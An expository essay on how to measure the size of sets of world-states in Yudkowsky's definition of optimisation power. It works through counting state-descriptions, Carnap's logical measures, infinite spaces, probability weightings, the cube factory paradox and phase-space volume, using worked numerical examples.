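# How to Measure the Size of a Set of World-States in Definitions of Optimisation Power

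## Optimisation power and the sets it has to measure

Optimisation power measures, in bits, how strongly a process steers the world towards outcomes that rank high on some scale of better and worse. The concept belongs to agent foundations, a branch of theoretical research that tries to define goals, agents and optimisers mathematically. Only a small fraction of possible outcomes suits any particular purpose, so a process that reliably brings about one of those outcomes does something that would almost never happen by chance. Calculating optimisation power means measuring that fraction, which requires a rule for the size of a set of possibilities.

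*Optimization* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses a Toyota Corolla as its first example. The car contains on the order of 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements would count as a vehicle. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse. Planning is similar, since few of the many legal moves in a chess position are winning ones. The Corolla is optimised even though other arrangements of the same atoms would be faster or safer, because its designers had to find a very small target to get a car that runs at all.

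### From a ranking to a number of bits

Yudkowsky gives the same recipe in this essay and in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which followed later that year:

1. Take the process's preference ordering, a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better.
2. Find the outcome x that the process reached, and collect every outcome that ranks level with x or above it. This collection is the target set, T(x).
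3. Divide the size of the target set by the size of the whole space of outcomes, Ω. The result is the share of the space that would have been at least as good.
4. Take minus the base-two logarithm of that share.

If μ stands for whatever rule gives sets their sizes, the optimisation power of reaching x is

OP(x) = −log₂( μ(T(x)) / μ(Ω) ).

A process that lands in the better half of the space has exerted one bit of optimisation power. Each further bit halves the share of the space that the target occupies, so twenty bits correspond to a target of about one millionth of the space. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because the shares in interesting cases are exponentially small. Yudkowsky remarks that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

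Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), a later attempt to make the idea more rigorous, spells out the properties of the ordering. It is transitive, so the outcomes fall into a line, and it permits ties. It is also total, meaning that any two outcomes can be compared, because otherwise one could not tell whether a process deserves credit for getting above a given outcome. It ranks outcomes without defining how far apart they are. Nothing has to represent the ordering, either. In one of Altair's examples, space probes land on a cratered planet and roll downhill, and one can measure their movement against the ordering "lower is better" although no part of a probe represents it. Without a consistent ranking, the method cannot be applied. In Yudkowsky's example, gene variant A outcompetes B, B outcompetes C and C outcompetes A, so a population that keeps going through this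 cycle is not optimising.

### World-states, predicates and measures

The outcomes in the recipe are world-states. A world-state is one complete way that the world, or the part of it being modelled, could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the related philosophical notion of a possible world as a maximally inclusive situation, one that leaves nothing out. For small models, a construction by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap is more practical. Carnap fixed a language and formed a "state-description" by choosing, for each atomic sentence, either that sentence or its negation (*Intensional Logic*, in the same encyclopedia). A panel of four switches can be described with four atomic sentences, "switch 1 is on", "switch 2 is on" and so on. Two choices for each sentence give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 state-descriptions, which are the panel's world-states.

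A predicate is a condition, stated in some language, that each world-state either satisfies or fails. "At least three switches are on" and "switch 2 is off" are both predicates. The extension of a predicate is the set of world-states that satisfy it. Different predicates can have the same extension, as "at least three switches are on" and "at most one switch is off" do. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a less trivial example from geometry, where "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" differ in meaning but apply to the same triangles.

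Every target set is the extension of a predicate, namely "ranks at least as high as x". Conversely, a goal that can only be met or missed is an ordering with two levels: the states that satisfy the predicate and, below them, all the rest. Altair's example is a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from another planet. Any state with the samples safely on Earth ranks high, and all other states are roughly equally bad. The target set is the extension of the goal if the rocket succeeds, and the whole space if it fails, in which case the power is zero.

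The remaining term, μ, is a measure, a rule that gives sets non-negative sizes so that the sizes of disjoint sets (sets with no member in common) add up. The University of Manchester lecture notes *Measures* state this for both finite and infinite sequences of disjoint sets, and require the empty set to have size zero. In infinite spaces, it may be impossible to give every set a size, but this problem does not arise with sixteen states. It follows from additivity and non-negativity that a subset is never larger than the set that contains it. If B lies inside C, and D is the part of C outside B, then B and D are disjoint and together make up C, so μ(C) = μ(B) + μ(D). Since μ(D) cannot be negative, μ(C) is at least μ(B).

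Optimisation power needs a measure of size that is both monotone and additive. The target set for an outcome contains everything ranked at least as high, so the target set for a better outcome lies inside the target set for a worse one. If a subset could be larger than the set containing it, a better result might count as fewer bits of optimisation. Additivity makes the sizes of the target set and its complement sum to the size of the whole space, which is necessary for treating the target set's size as a share of that space.

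### Four switches

Suppose a process acts on the panel, its ordering ranks states by how many switches are on, and every state counts once. The states fall into five levels.

| Switches on | States at this level | States at least as good | Share of the 16 | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.09 bits |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 0.69 | 0.54 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.31 | 1.68 bits |
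| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 4 bits |

If the process leaves three switches on, five states are at least as good as the result, namely the four with exactly three on and the one with all four on. The power is log₂(16/5), about 1.68 bits. If the process leaves all four on, only that state is at least as good, and the power is log₂(16/1), or 4 bits.

The last switch therefore accounts for more than half of the total. Altair shows the same pattern with three coins ranked by heads, and it becomes more marked as the number of items grows. With n switches, all on is worth n bits and one short of all on is worth n − log₂(n + 1), so a process that gets 99 of 100 switches right scores about 6.7 bits less than one that gets them all right. Altair calls the difference between two states' scores relative optimisation, and thinks it will usually matter more than the score of a single state. One reason is that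 a state can score above zero without any optimiser. A state in the middle of a long ranking scores one bit, and on the switch panel, if each of the sixteen states is equally likely, the average score is about 0.9 bits.

We measure the set of all states at least as good as the outcome, even though the process reached only one of them, because the ordering affects the result by determining which other states belong in the set. Each arrangement of the four switches is one in sixteen, so a rule that measured the outcome alone would give 4 bits to every arrangement, including all four switches off.

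This choice causes a problem when the number is used as evidence. Yudkowsky reads the power of an outcome as the surprise it would cause someone who believed that no optimiser was present, and takes highly optimised events to be strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual event is with an optimiser compared with how probable it is without one. If everyone knew that any optimiser around would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against there being one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right, and inferring an optimiser from bits requires some assumption about what optimisers of various strengths tend to achieve. The objection does not affect the score's use as a statement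 of how good a result is relative to a measure.

Other readers complained that the formula leaves out effort. It doesn't count trials, time or materials, so an exhaustive search of every possibility would usually come out as the best method. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky keeps the definition of power unchanged and reserves the word "intelligence" for power divided by the resources the process used. Evolution has produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build, but it is stupid by that standard because it uses so many resources. This ratio still contains the original number of bits, so it depends on the measure used to calculate them.

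### The measure as an input

The recipe does not specify which measure to use. *Measuring Optimization Power* requires "a measure of the space of outcomes" as well as a preference ordering, and mentions counting as a possible measure when there are finitely many discrete outcomes. Counting is a natural choice for the switch panel, but it is still a choice. Suppose the switches are loose, and each is independently on three-quarters of the time if nobody touches the panel. We can then use each state's probability as its size. The state with all four switches on has size (3/4)⁴ = 81/256, so reaching it takes 1.66 bits instead of 4. Reaching a state with three on takes 0.44 bits instead of 1.68. Only the measure has changed; the states, the ranking and the process are the same. Probabilities that describe what would happen without the optimiser form a default distribution, and Yudkowsky's discussion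 of surprise in the absence of optimisation suggests using one. Counting is the special case in which every state is equally likely.

Yudkowsky also notices that people implicitly use measures of their own. Solutions that are obvious to humans seem likely from the outset, so reaching one does not look like an achievement, however hard a chimpanzee would find it. Yudkowsky thinks people say that AI has made no progress partly because they judge machines by a measure that already gives most of the weight to anything a person finds easy. He treats human impressiveness as a separate and messier quantity, but formally the person and the imagined chimpanzee apply the same formula with different measures.

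Later accounts make the dependence explicit. Altair treats the probabilities as an input separate from the ordering and says there is not always an objective way to choose them, since they depend on what one wants to measure against. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, a forum post that proposes a close variant of Yudkowsky's measure, holds that optimisation power has no value until someone specifies four things: the possible configurations, the sets of configurations that count as events, a probability measure on those events, and the objectives.

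The ordering is an input too, and a careless choice of ordering can make the result worthless. Suppose someone tosses a coin thirty times and writes down the random-looking string that comes up. Relative to an ordering that ranks this exact string above all others, the coin has exerted thirty bits of optimisation power. The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that, without some restriction on the preferences one is willing to consider, any behaviour optimises something. Yudkowsky replied in terms of message length: calling a system an optimiser is worthwhile only if a message stating its preferences and its power shortens the total description of what one later observes. A preference copied from thirty coin tosses after the event does not shorten that description. The reply uses a second quantity, the number of bits needed to specify the target, which does not appear in the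 formula for power.

The size of a target could be measured in two ways. One is to count the states that satisfy the predicate, or add up their weights. The other is to count the bits needed to state the predicate in a fixed language. If that language is a programming language, the length of the shortest program that specifies the predicate is its Kolmogorov complexity. In simple cases, smaller sets have longer descriptions. "Switch 1 is on" leaves eight states, and each further clause of the same kind lengthens the description and halves the number of states that remain. This relation can fail because description length depends on how compactly the language can pick out the states, not just on their number or weight. "All switches are on" is a short phrase for a single state, whereas eight states with no common pattern make up half the space and may have to be listed one by one.

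## Counting elementary states that satisfy a predicate

The simplest way to measure a predicate is to count the state-descriptions that satisfy it and divide by the total. Long before anyone applied this rule to optimisers, logicians worked it out to measure how probable a sentence is in the absence of evidence and how much information it carries. Their formula for information is the same one Yudkowsky uses for optimisation power.

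### From truth tables to bits

An early version appears in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). Every proposition in Wittgenstein's system is a combination of elementary propositions, so its truth table has a row for each way the elementary propositions could be true or false. Wittgenstein calls the rows in which a proposition is true its truth-grounds. The probability that a proposition r gives to a proposition s is the number of truth-grounds they share, divided by the number of truth-grounds of r. On the panel of four switches, let r be "switch 1 is on", which is true in eight rows, and let s be "at least three switches are on". Four of those eight rows also make s true, so r gives s a probability of 1/2. If r is a tautology, true in all sixteen rows, the probability is 5/16, the share of the whole space that s takes up.

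In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap replaced the rows with state-descriptions and the truth-grounds with the range of a sentence, the class of state-descriptions in which it holds. He allowed the state-descriptions to have any positive weights that add up to 1, so the size of a sentence is the total weight of its range and need not be a count. He rejected the general form of the principle of indifference because it leads to contradictions. That principle would make the weights equal, on the grounds that logic gives no reason to favour one state over another.

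Seven years later, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, used ranges to measure how much a sentence tells us, on the principle that a sentence is more informative the more states it rules out. Their running example is a census of three people, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Six yes-or-no facts give 64 state-descriptions. "a is a young man and b is a young woman" leaves both facts about c open, so it holds in four state-descriptions and rules out sixty. If m is the size of a sentence's range, here 4/64, the two amounts they define are

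cont = 1 − m and inf = −log₂ m.

The census sentence has a cont of 15/16 and an inf of 4 bits. Inf uses the same formula as optimisation power, with the range of a sentence in place of the target set.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel introduced inf because cont treats independent facts unequally. Suppose someone learns, one switch at a time, that all four switches are on. The four reports add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 to cont, although the last is as informative as the first. Carnap and Bar-Hillel therefore required that inf add up over independent sentences and equal 1 for a single basic sentence. A conjunction of n independent basic sentences then has an inf of n. It is true in a share 2⁻ⁿ of the states, so inf must be minus the base-two logarithm of that share.

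Optimisation power adds up in the same way. Stuart Armstrong's *Thoughts and problems with Eliezer's measure of optimization power* describes a system that controls two independent processes and hits a quarter of one space (2 bits) and an eighth of the other (3 bits). The joint target fills 1/32 of the joint space, which is 5 bits. Without independence, the sum can be badly wrong. In one of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's examples, an individual could have any of 64 combinations of properties. Two sentences each narrow these to 32, but only one combination satisfies both. Each sentence carries one bit, and together they carry six. An optimiser that meets two easy goals at once may therefore have hit a very small target.

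A sentence has the same information, inf, whether it is true or false. A contradiction has infinite inf because it rules out every state, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel call it "too informative to be true". Optimisation power instead belongs to a process, which gets credit only for a state it actually reached. Its target set therefore contains at least one state, so in a finite space with equal weights its power cannot exceed the base-two logarithm of the number of states.

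### What counts as one state

The count depends on which states are elementary in the model, meaning that they are not divided any further. Suppose a lamp is either lit or unlit. "Lit" covers 1/2 of the states, so a process that gets the lamp lit exerts 1 bit of optimisation power. If the model instead distinguishes red, green and blue light, the lamp is lit in three of four states. The power falls to log₂(4/3), about 0.42 bits, although the lamp, the process and the goal are the same. Treating the elementary states as equally probable also gives "lit" a probability of 1/2 in one model and 3/4 in the other, which is the kind of contradiction that worried Carnap.

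To see when this happens, take a predicate with share p. Let a finer model split each state that satisfies it into a states, and each remaining state into b states. The new share is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Splitting every state of the lamp into the same number of finer states doesn't change the share that satisfies "lit". For example, if the model also records whether a coin in the next room shows heads, "lit" holds in two states out of four, which is still 1/2. If the lit and unlit states are split into different numbers, the share can take almost any value between 0 and 1. A model that distinguished 1,023 arrangements of dust on an unlit lamp, but ignored the dust on a lit one, would give "lit" a share of 1/1,024, or 10 bits.

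It is not always obvious whether a detail splits the states equally. If "colour" means the colour of the lamp's glass, the lamp has a colour whether or not it is lit, so there are six states and "lit" keeps its share of 1/2. If "colour" means the colour of the light, the extra detail divides only the lit states. In Carnap's languages, a new atomic sentence is always independent of the old ones, so adding it splits every state in two and leaves the existing shares unchanged. Shares can change when a detail exists in some states but not others, or when one vocabulary replaces another.

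Independence is a restrictive assumption. If "the light is red", "the light is green" and "the light is blue" are atomic sentences, there are eight ways to affirm or deny them, including some in which the light has more than one colour. A count that assumes independence includes all eight and gives "lit" a share of 7/8. Kemeny (1953), in *A logical measure function*, removed this requirement by counting models, the assignments of properties that the rules of the language allow. Four of the eight combinations obey the rule that the light has at most one colour, and the light is lit in three of them, so the share is 3/4 again. Kemeny's method also covers richer languages than the earlier measures did, and it agrees with Carnap's wherever Carnap's applies. It makes the count consistent with the rules of a language but does not determine whether the language should mention colours.

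Logic doesn't settle that either. The *Tractatus* holds that we cannot list the elementary propositions in advance and that the application of logic determines what they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap took logical probability to be entirely relative to a linguistic framework. Two people may agree on every fact about the lamp and still give "lit" shares of 1/2 and 3/4. Max Black complained that Wittgenstein's theory of probability works only given the ideal language of the *Tractatus*. Cuffaro, in *Wittgenstein on Prior Probabilities*, attributes this criticism to a misunderstanding of Wittgenstein. Whoever is right, anyone who measures an optimiser by counting states needs a privileged list of them, and usually no ideal language is available to supply one.

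The forum post *mathematical measures of optimization power* gives examples of possible world-states as different as lists of particles' positions and velocities, wave functions of the universe, and, in a limited domain, the chess positions that could follow the next move. A bit in one of these models is not comparable with a bit in another. The rules of chess determine the states in a model of a chessboard, but somebody has to choose what the states are in a model of the whole world.

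Armstrong points out a further complication when the optimiser is part of the world. Suppose there are eight equally likely states and a system S brings about the second best. The states are equally likely only if S is absent, because its presence makes the other seven impossible. A complete description of the world also includes whether S exists, so the outcome S produced is, strictly speaking, not one of the eight states counted. To compare them, we have to group states that are the same "apart from S". This choice of grain is hard to specify precisely if S has large effects on everything around it.

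### Equal states or equal totals

Even when the list of states is fixed, Carnap's own work contains a serious alternative to counting. Carnap and Bar-Hillel compare two ways of weighting state-descriptions. The measure m_D gives every state-description the same weight, which amounts to counting them. The measure m* groups state-descriptions that differ only in which individual is which, gives every group the same weight, and divides that weight equally among the group's members.

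On the switch panel, arrangements belong to the same group if they have the same number of switches on. There are five groups, for zero to four switches on, and each gets 1/5. "All on" is alone in its group and gets the full 1/5, whereas each of the six arrangements with two switches on gets 1/30.

| Switches on | Share at least as good, equal weight per state | Power | Share at least as good, equal weight per number on | Power |
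|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 15/16 | 0.09 bits | 4/5 | 0.32 bits |
| 2 | 11/16 | 0.54 bits | 3/5 | 0.74 bits |
| 3 | 5/16 | 1.68 bits | 2/5 | 1.32 bits |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/5 | 2.32 bits |

Moving from equal weights to m* raises the score for getting one or two switches on and lowers the score for getting three or four on. The difference for "all on" grows quickly with the number of switches. With a hundred switches, "all on" scores 100 bits under equal weights and log₂ 101, about 6.7 bits, under m*.

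Carnap favours m* because it supports inductive reasoning. Suppose we have seen that switches 1, 2 and 3 are on. Two state-descriptions remain. m_D gives them equal weights, so the probability that switch 4 is on is 1/2, the same as before we looked. Someone who reasons with m_D can never learn from experience. Under m*, "all on" has weight 1/5 and "the first three on, the fourth off" has weight 1/20, so the probability that the fourth is on is 4/5. Carnap and Bar-Hillel think that m_D suits situations where induction matters little. They note that equal weights seem very plausible to untrained common sense but are a poor basis for science.

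An optimiser's score need not use the measure that is best for induction. On the panel, m* gives the same probabilities as a mechanism that picks a probability at random between 0 and 1, then turns each switch on with that probability. These switches tend to agree, so finding them all on is not very surprising. Equal weights correspond to setting each switch by an independent fair coin flip. Which measure is appropriate depends on how the panel behaves without an optimiser, which can't be determined from the language or the number of states.

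### The size of the outer space

A common objection to *Measuring Optimization Power* is that the denominator, the total number of states, is often arbitrary. A comment on Armstrong's post gives the example of finding the smallest prime between a million and a billion, and then the smallest between a million and a trillion. The answer to both is 1,000,003, and anyone who tests the candidates in order finds it on the third try, whatever the upper limit is. Yet if every whole number in the interval counts as a state, the answer scores 29.9 bits when the limit is a billion and 39.9 bits when it is a trillion. Counting only the primes lowers the scores to 25.6 and 35.1 bits but leaves most of the gap between them.

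Armstrong credits the point to Tim Tyler and gives a version with a printer. An agent has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, printing 0 counts as about 33 bits of optimisation, and if it can handle twenty, about 66. The decision is equally obvious in both cases, but the twenty-digit printer can print many more numbers that the agent likes less.

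One reply is to use the score only for comparing processes in the same space. Suppose one program returns 1,000,003 and another returns 1,000,033, the next prime. One number is at least as good as the first program's answer and two are at least as good as the second's, so their scores differ by exactly one bit. This is true whether the limit is a billion or a trillion, because the size of the whole space appears in both scores and cancels. The method works well for ranking prime-finders, but not for deciding whether a prime-finder is a stronger optimiser than a chess program, because their scores have different denominators.

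Another reply is to base the denominator on what the optimiser can do. A commenter on *mathematical measures of optimization power* proposes replacing the optimiser's output with random noise. For an AI system whose only contact with the world is a one-gigabit network connection, every signal the connection could carry would get equal weight. A paralysed person would then not count as less intelligent, because no signal from the brain can raise the arm, so the comparison excludes raising it. The poster answers that forest fires and natural selection have no clear list of outputs, and that equal weights need a justification. Random outputs are also an odd baseline, since a car with random inputs to its controls does far more damage than a parked one. The proposal would at least stop anyone from choosing the limit after the fact, but the twenty-digit printer would still score 33 bits more than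 the ten-digit one because it has more possible outputs.

One can also accept the result, since a random draw from below a trillion really is about a thousand times less likely to hit 1,000,003 than a random draw from below a billion. On this view, the objection's mistake is to treat the number as a measure of difficulty. A comment in the discussion *How to measure optimisation power* describes two tasks that get the same score but differ greatly in difficulty. In one, the system gets x and z and must find y such that x + y = z. In the other, it gets a logical formula and must find an assignment of true and false to the variables that makes the formula true (a problem known as SAT). If each task has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers and only one is correct, success scores 1,000 bits in both. Subtraction solves the first at once, but no known method solves every case of the second efficiently. The commenter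 concludes that a definition that rates a calculator as highly as a universal SAT solver is not very useful.

I think that conclusion is right about capability and wrong about the definition.

In both tasks, the bits correctly measure how rare the result would be under random choice. Ranking solvers requires tests on many problems, including ones where the easy methods fail.

### Infinite spaces

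Counting is not useful when there are infinitely many states. Suppose Armstrong's printer can print numbers of any length. If the agent prefers smaller numbers, only finitely many are at least as good as the one it prints, which is a zero share of all the numbers. The agent therefore has infinite optimisation power whether it prints 0 or a trillion. If it prefers larger numbers, all but finitely many are at least as good as the one it prints, so it has zero bits of optimisation power whatever it prints.

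Giving every whole number the same weight does not solve this, because the total is infinite if the weight is positive and zero if the weight is zero. We could instead calculate the share of the first n numbers that satisfy the predicate and take the limit as n grows, but the limit can depend on the order of the list. Even numbers have a share of 1/2 in the usual order and 1/3 if we list two odd numbers before each even one. These limits also lack the additivity that a measure requires, because each single number has a share of zero while all of them together have a share of 1.

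Optimisation power can be infinite even when there are only a few world-states. In Armstrong's example, eight equally likely states X0 to X7 have utilities from 0 to 7, where utility is a numerical score for how good a state is. Reaching X7 counts as 3 bits, X6 as 2 and X4 as 1. Suppose a system can only achieve a fifty-fifty gamble between X4 and X7. Averaging gives 2 bits, the same as X6. If the utility of X7 rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than X6. If the utility of X6 then rises to one less than ten trillion, X6 becomes far better than the gamble. The counts stay the same throughout, so both still get 2 bits. Counting every gamble as an outcome does not help, because there are infinitely many gambles. The certainty of X7 is then a single point in a continuum, so its share is zero and its power is infinite.

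Carnap dealt with infinitely many individuals by taking the limit of the measures for larger and larger finite languages, where such a limit exists. For a panel with N switches and equal weights, "every switch is on" has a share of 2⁻ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows, while the share of "some switch is on" tends to 1. Many different goals therefore end up with infinite power or none. Kemeny describes a way to keep more of the information by making the measure's value a function of the number of individuals and ranking these functions by how they behave as that number grows. If each switch also has a light, "every switch is on" has the function 2⁻ᴺ and "every switch and every light is on" has 4⁻ᴺ. Both tend to zero, but the second shrinks faster, so it is the smaller target. This restores the comparison but does not produce a finite number of bits. It also does not help with a sentence that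 is true only in infinite models, because such a sentence has measure zero for every finite number of individuals.

### The difficulty of counting

In a finite space the count always exists, but it may be impractical to compute. Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe the calculation as easy. One rewrites the sentence as a list of alternatives, each of which affirms or denies every atomic sentence in the original. With n atomic sentences and m alternatives, the result is n − log₂ m bits. For example, "Switch 1 or switch 2 is on" has two atomic sentences and three alternatives, so the result is 2 − log₂ 3, or about 0.42 bits.

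The list of alternatives can be enormous. "An odd number of the hundred switches are on" has 2⁹⁹, more than 10²⁹. Here there is a shortcut: flipping switch 1 pairs each odd arrangement with an even one, so exactly half of all arrangements are odd. Nobody knows a shortcut that works for every formula. Computer scientists call the problem of counting a formula's satisfying assignments #SAT, pronounced "sharp SAT". It is at least as hard as SAT, because knowing the count also tells you whether any assignment satisfies the formula. A fast exact method for #SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check.

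Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, a formula may consist of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative fixes a few switches and leaves the others free. Any alternative that does not contradict itself provides a solution, but counting all the solutions requires allowing for the overlaps between alternatives. The negation of such a formula is a list of requirements joined by "and", the standard form of a SAT problem. With n switches, the solution counts for a formula and its negation add up to 2ⁿ, so a fast method of counting solutions to the easy formulas would also count solutions to the hard ones.

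An estimate is often good enough, since a factor-of-two error in the count changes the power by only one bit. Random sampling works for large targets. If a predicate holds in a tenth of all states, a few thousand random states are enough to estimate that fraction. For a 40-bit target, however, one would expect only one hit in about a trillion samples. Approximate counting programs avoid this problem by adding random constraints that each cut the space roughly in half, and using a SAT solver to check how many solutions remain. They can handle much smaller targets than sampling can, as long as the solver can solve the resulting formulas.

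## Weighting states with a probability or volume measure

A measure can give a finite answer where counting fails, because it can give states different weights. For the printer that can print whole numbers of any length, counting gave the user either infinite optimisation power or none, whatever number came out. Suppose that when nobody is using the printer, it prints 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, 2 an eighth of the time and so on. These weights add up to 1 although there are infinitely many numbers. If an agent prefers large numbers and prints 10, the outcomes at least as good are the numbers from 10 up, which have a total weight of 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent has 10 bits of optimisation power. If an agent prefers small numbers and prints 0, the only outcome at least as good is 0 itself, which has a weight of 1/2, so the agent has 1 bit.

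In a continuous space, a single state usually has zero probability, but a range of states need not. The forum author mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, uses this fact to extend Yudkowsky's formula. If p is the density of the default distribution, the power of reaching outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ ∫_{x′ ⪰ x} p(x′) dx′,

where x′ ⪰ x means that x′ ranks at least as high as x. The integral is the default probability of doing at least as well as x. There is no denominator because the whole space has probability 1. With finitely many outcomes, a sum replaces the integral, and two bits always mean that the default had a one-in-four chance of doing this well.

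The same post defines the power of an action whose result is uncertain. If the action a gives the outcomes a density pₐ, its power is the average

OP(a) = ∫ pₐ(x) OP(x) dx.

On the panel of loose switches, an action with a 50% chance of leaving all four on (1.66 bits) and a 50% chance of leaving three on (0.44 bits) has an expected power of 1.05 bits.

If outcomes are continuous and no two tie, an action that changes nothing scores an average of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, on this scale rather than zero. One default outcome in ten falls in the best tenth, one in a hundred in the best hundredth, and so on, so the probability q inside the logarithm is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average of −log₂ q over that interval is 1/ln 2. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests treating the default's own average score as the counterpart of entropy. In the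 continuous case, however, this average is the same for every default distribution and every ordering without ties, so it can't be used to distinguish between distributions. It can be used as a baseline, since an action improves on the default, on average, only if its expected power is above 1.44 bits.

### Uniform in what?

If nobody knows the default distribution, we can spread the weight evenly over the space, but the result depends on which quantity we use to describe the space. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrates this in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) with a factory that makes cubes with sides of at most 2 cm. Schwarz explains in *Simplicity and indifference* that the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over the possible side lengths, and 1/8 if we spread it evenly over the possible volumes. Spreading it evenly over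 the possible areas of a face gives 1/4.

Suppose an optimiser produces a cube with a side of exactly 1 cm. The optimiser's power depends on which quantity we treat as uniformly distributed and on whether it was aiming for small cubes or large ones.

| Uniform quantity | Range | Share with side at most 1 cm | Power if smaller is better | Power if larger is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0 to 2 cm | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
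| Face area | 0 to 4 cm² | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.19 bits |

The choice isn't limited to these three quantities. For any positive number k, if the side raised to the power k is uniformly distributed, the small cube scores k bits. In the lamp example, the share depended on which states were treated as elementary in the model, but here it varies even when everyone agrees on which cubes are possible.

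One respondent in the Physics Stack Exchange discussion *Significance of cube factory paradox* (2018) says there is no paradox, since a random quantity and its square generally have different distributions. That is correct, and it is why "give every cube equal weight" has no definite meaning: a distribution that is uniform over side lengths is not uniform over volumes. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* argues that whether a more careful version of the principle of indifference could survive such examples depends on whether a suitable set of constraints on probability spaces exists, and that nobody has proved either that it does or that it cannot. In the meantime, an optimiser's score has to use some measure.

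Comparing scores within one space removed the arbitrary upper limit from the prime-finding example, but it helps less here. Suppose two machines aim for small cubes, and one makes a cube with a side of 1 cm while the other makes one with a side of 0.5 cm. The second machine scores higher under every measure in the table, but its lead is 1 bit if side is uniform and 3 bits if volume is. When the machines have different goals, the choice of measure can also change which one scores higher. A machine that aims for large cubes and makes one with a side of 1.2 cm scores 1.32 bits by side, which is more than the 1 bit scored by the machine that aimed for small cubes and made the 1 cm cube. By volume, it scores 0.35 bits, which is less than the other machine's 3 bits.

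Entropy doesn't supply a neutral measure either. Under the usual formula for continuous distributions, the entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of the length of its range, which depends on the units. For the side of the cube, it is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, in centimetres, log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, in millimetres, and log₂ 0.02, or −5.64 bits, in metres. Relative entropy, which compares a distribution with a reference measure, does not depend on the units, but someone has to choose the reference measure. The post *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) raises both difficulties in reply to a commenter who proposed entropy as the measure of size. A notion of distance has the same weakness, because cubes that are evenly spaced by side are not evenly spaced by volume.

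A continuous space therefore needs a measure from somewhere else. Physics, a counterfactual history and an observer's beliefs have all been candidates.

### Volume in phase space

In classical mechanics, a microstate of a closed system specifies the position and momentum of every particle, and phase space is the space of all microstates. Volume in phase space partly avoids the cube problem because it stays the same when one switches between the standard systems of position and momentum coordinates. By Liouville's theorem, a set of microstates also keeps the same volume as the system evolves, although its shape may change completely.

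Suppose a world has finitely many microstates and reversible laws. No two microstates can evolve into the same one, because that microstate would then have two possible pasts. A set of a thousand microstates therefore evolves into a set of a thousand, and the set of all microstates evolves into itself. If the world could start in any microstate, no process, however intelligent, can reduce the number of microstates it could end up in.

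This seems to rule out optimisation altogether. Yudkowsky answers in *Measuring Optimization Power* that an optimiser moves entropy out of the variables it cares about and into variables nobody cares about. In his example, a single switch determines whether the world is saved, and you don't know how it is set. You can force it to 1, but the second law of thermodynamics requires you to put one bit of entropy somewhere else, for instance by sending a photon of waste heat into space.

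In a miniature version, the switch is at 0 or 1, and the one place that can hold a photon starts out empty. The possible microstates are (0, empty) and (1, empty). A reversible operation that always leaves the switch at 1 has to send them to different microstates, say (1, photon) and (1, empty). There are still two possible microstates, but only one possible switch setting, and the uncertainty is now about whether there is a photon.

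This works only because the preferences ignore the photon. Suppose someone wants (1, empty) and regards every other microstate as equally bad. A reversible operation can't take two starting microstates to the same end state, so it can succeed from at most one. Yudkowsky concludes more generally that the second law would make optimisation impossible if our preferences did not separate the variables we care about from everything else.

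The same issue matters for a well-known definition that uses sets of states instead of a score. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small target set from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it along the way. A marble in a bowl qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, even if pushed. According to *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, Flint likes the definition partly because it excludes a stationary rock, whose target set is no smaller than the whole space.

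A closed system cannot meet this definition exactly if we measure both sets by phase-space volume and include every particle involved. If every microstate in the basin B has reached the target set T after an hour, those microstates still occupy as much volume as they did at the start. They all lie inside T, so T must be at least as large as B, but Flint's definition requires T to be smaller.

In a bowl without friction, the marble would roll back and forth forever. It settles only because friction turns its motion into heat, and the extra volume from its many possible starting positions goes into the many possible motions of the atoms in the bowl and the air. "The marble is at the bottom" is a small target among the marble's positions, but it includes an enormous number of microstates of the warmer surroundings. Flint's comparison therefore makes sense for a chosen set of variables, such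 as the marble's position, or for a system that exchanges heat with something outside the model, but we cannot use phase-space volume to decide which variables to choose.

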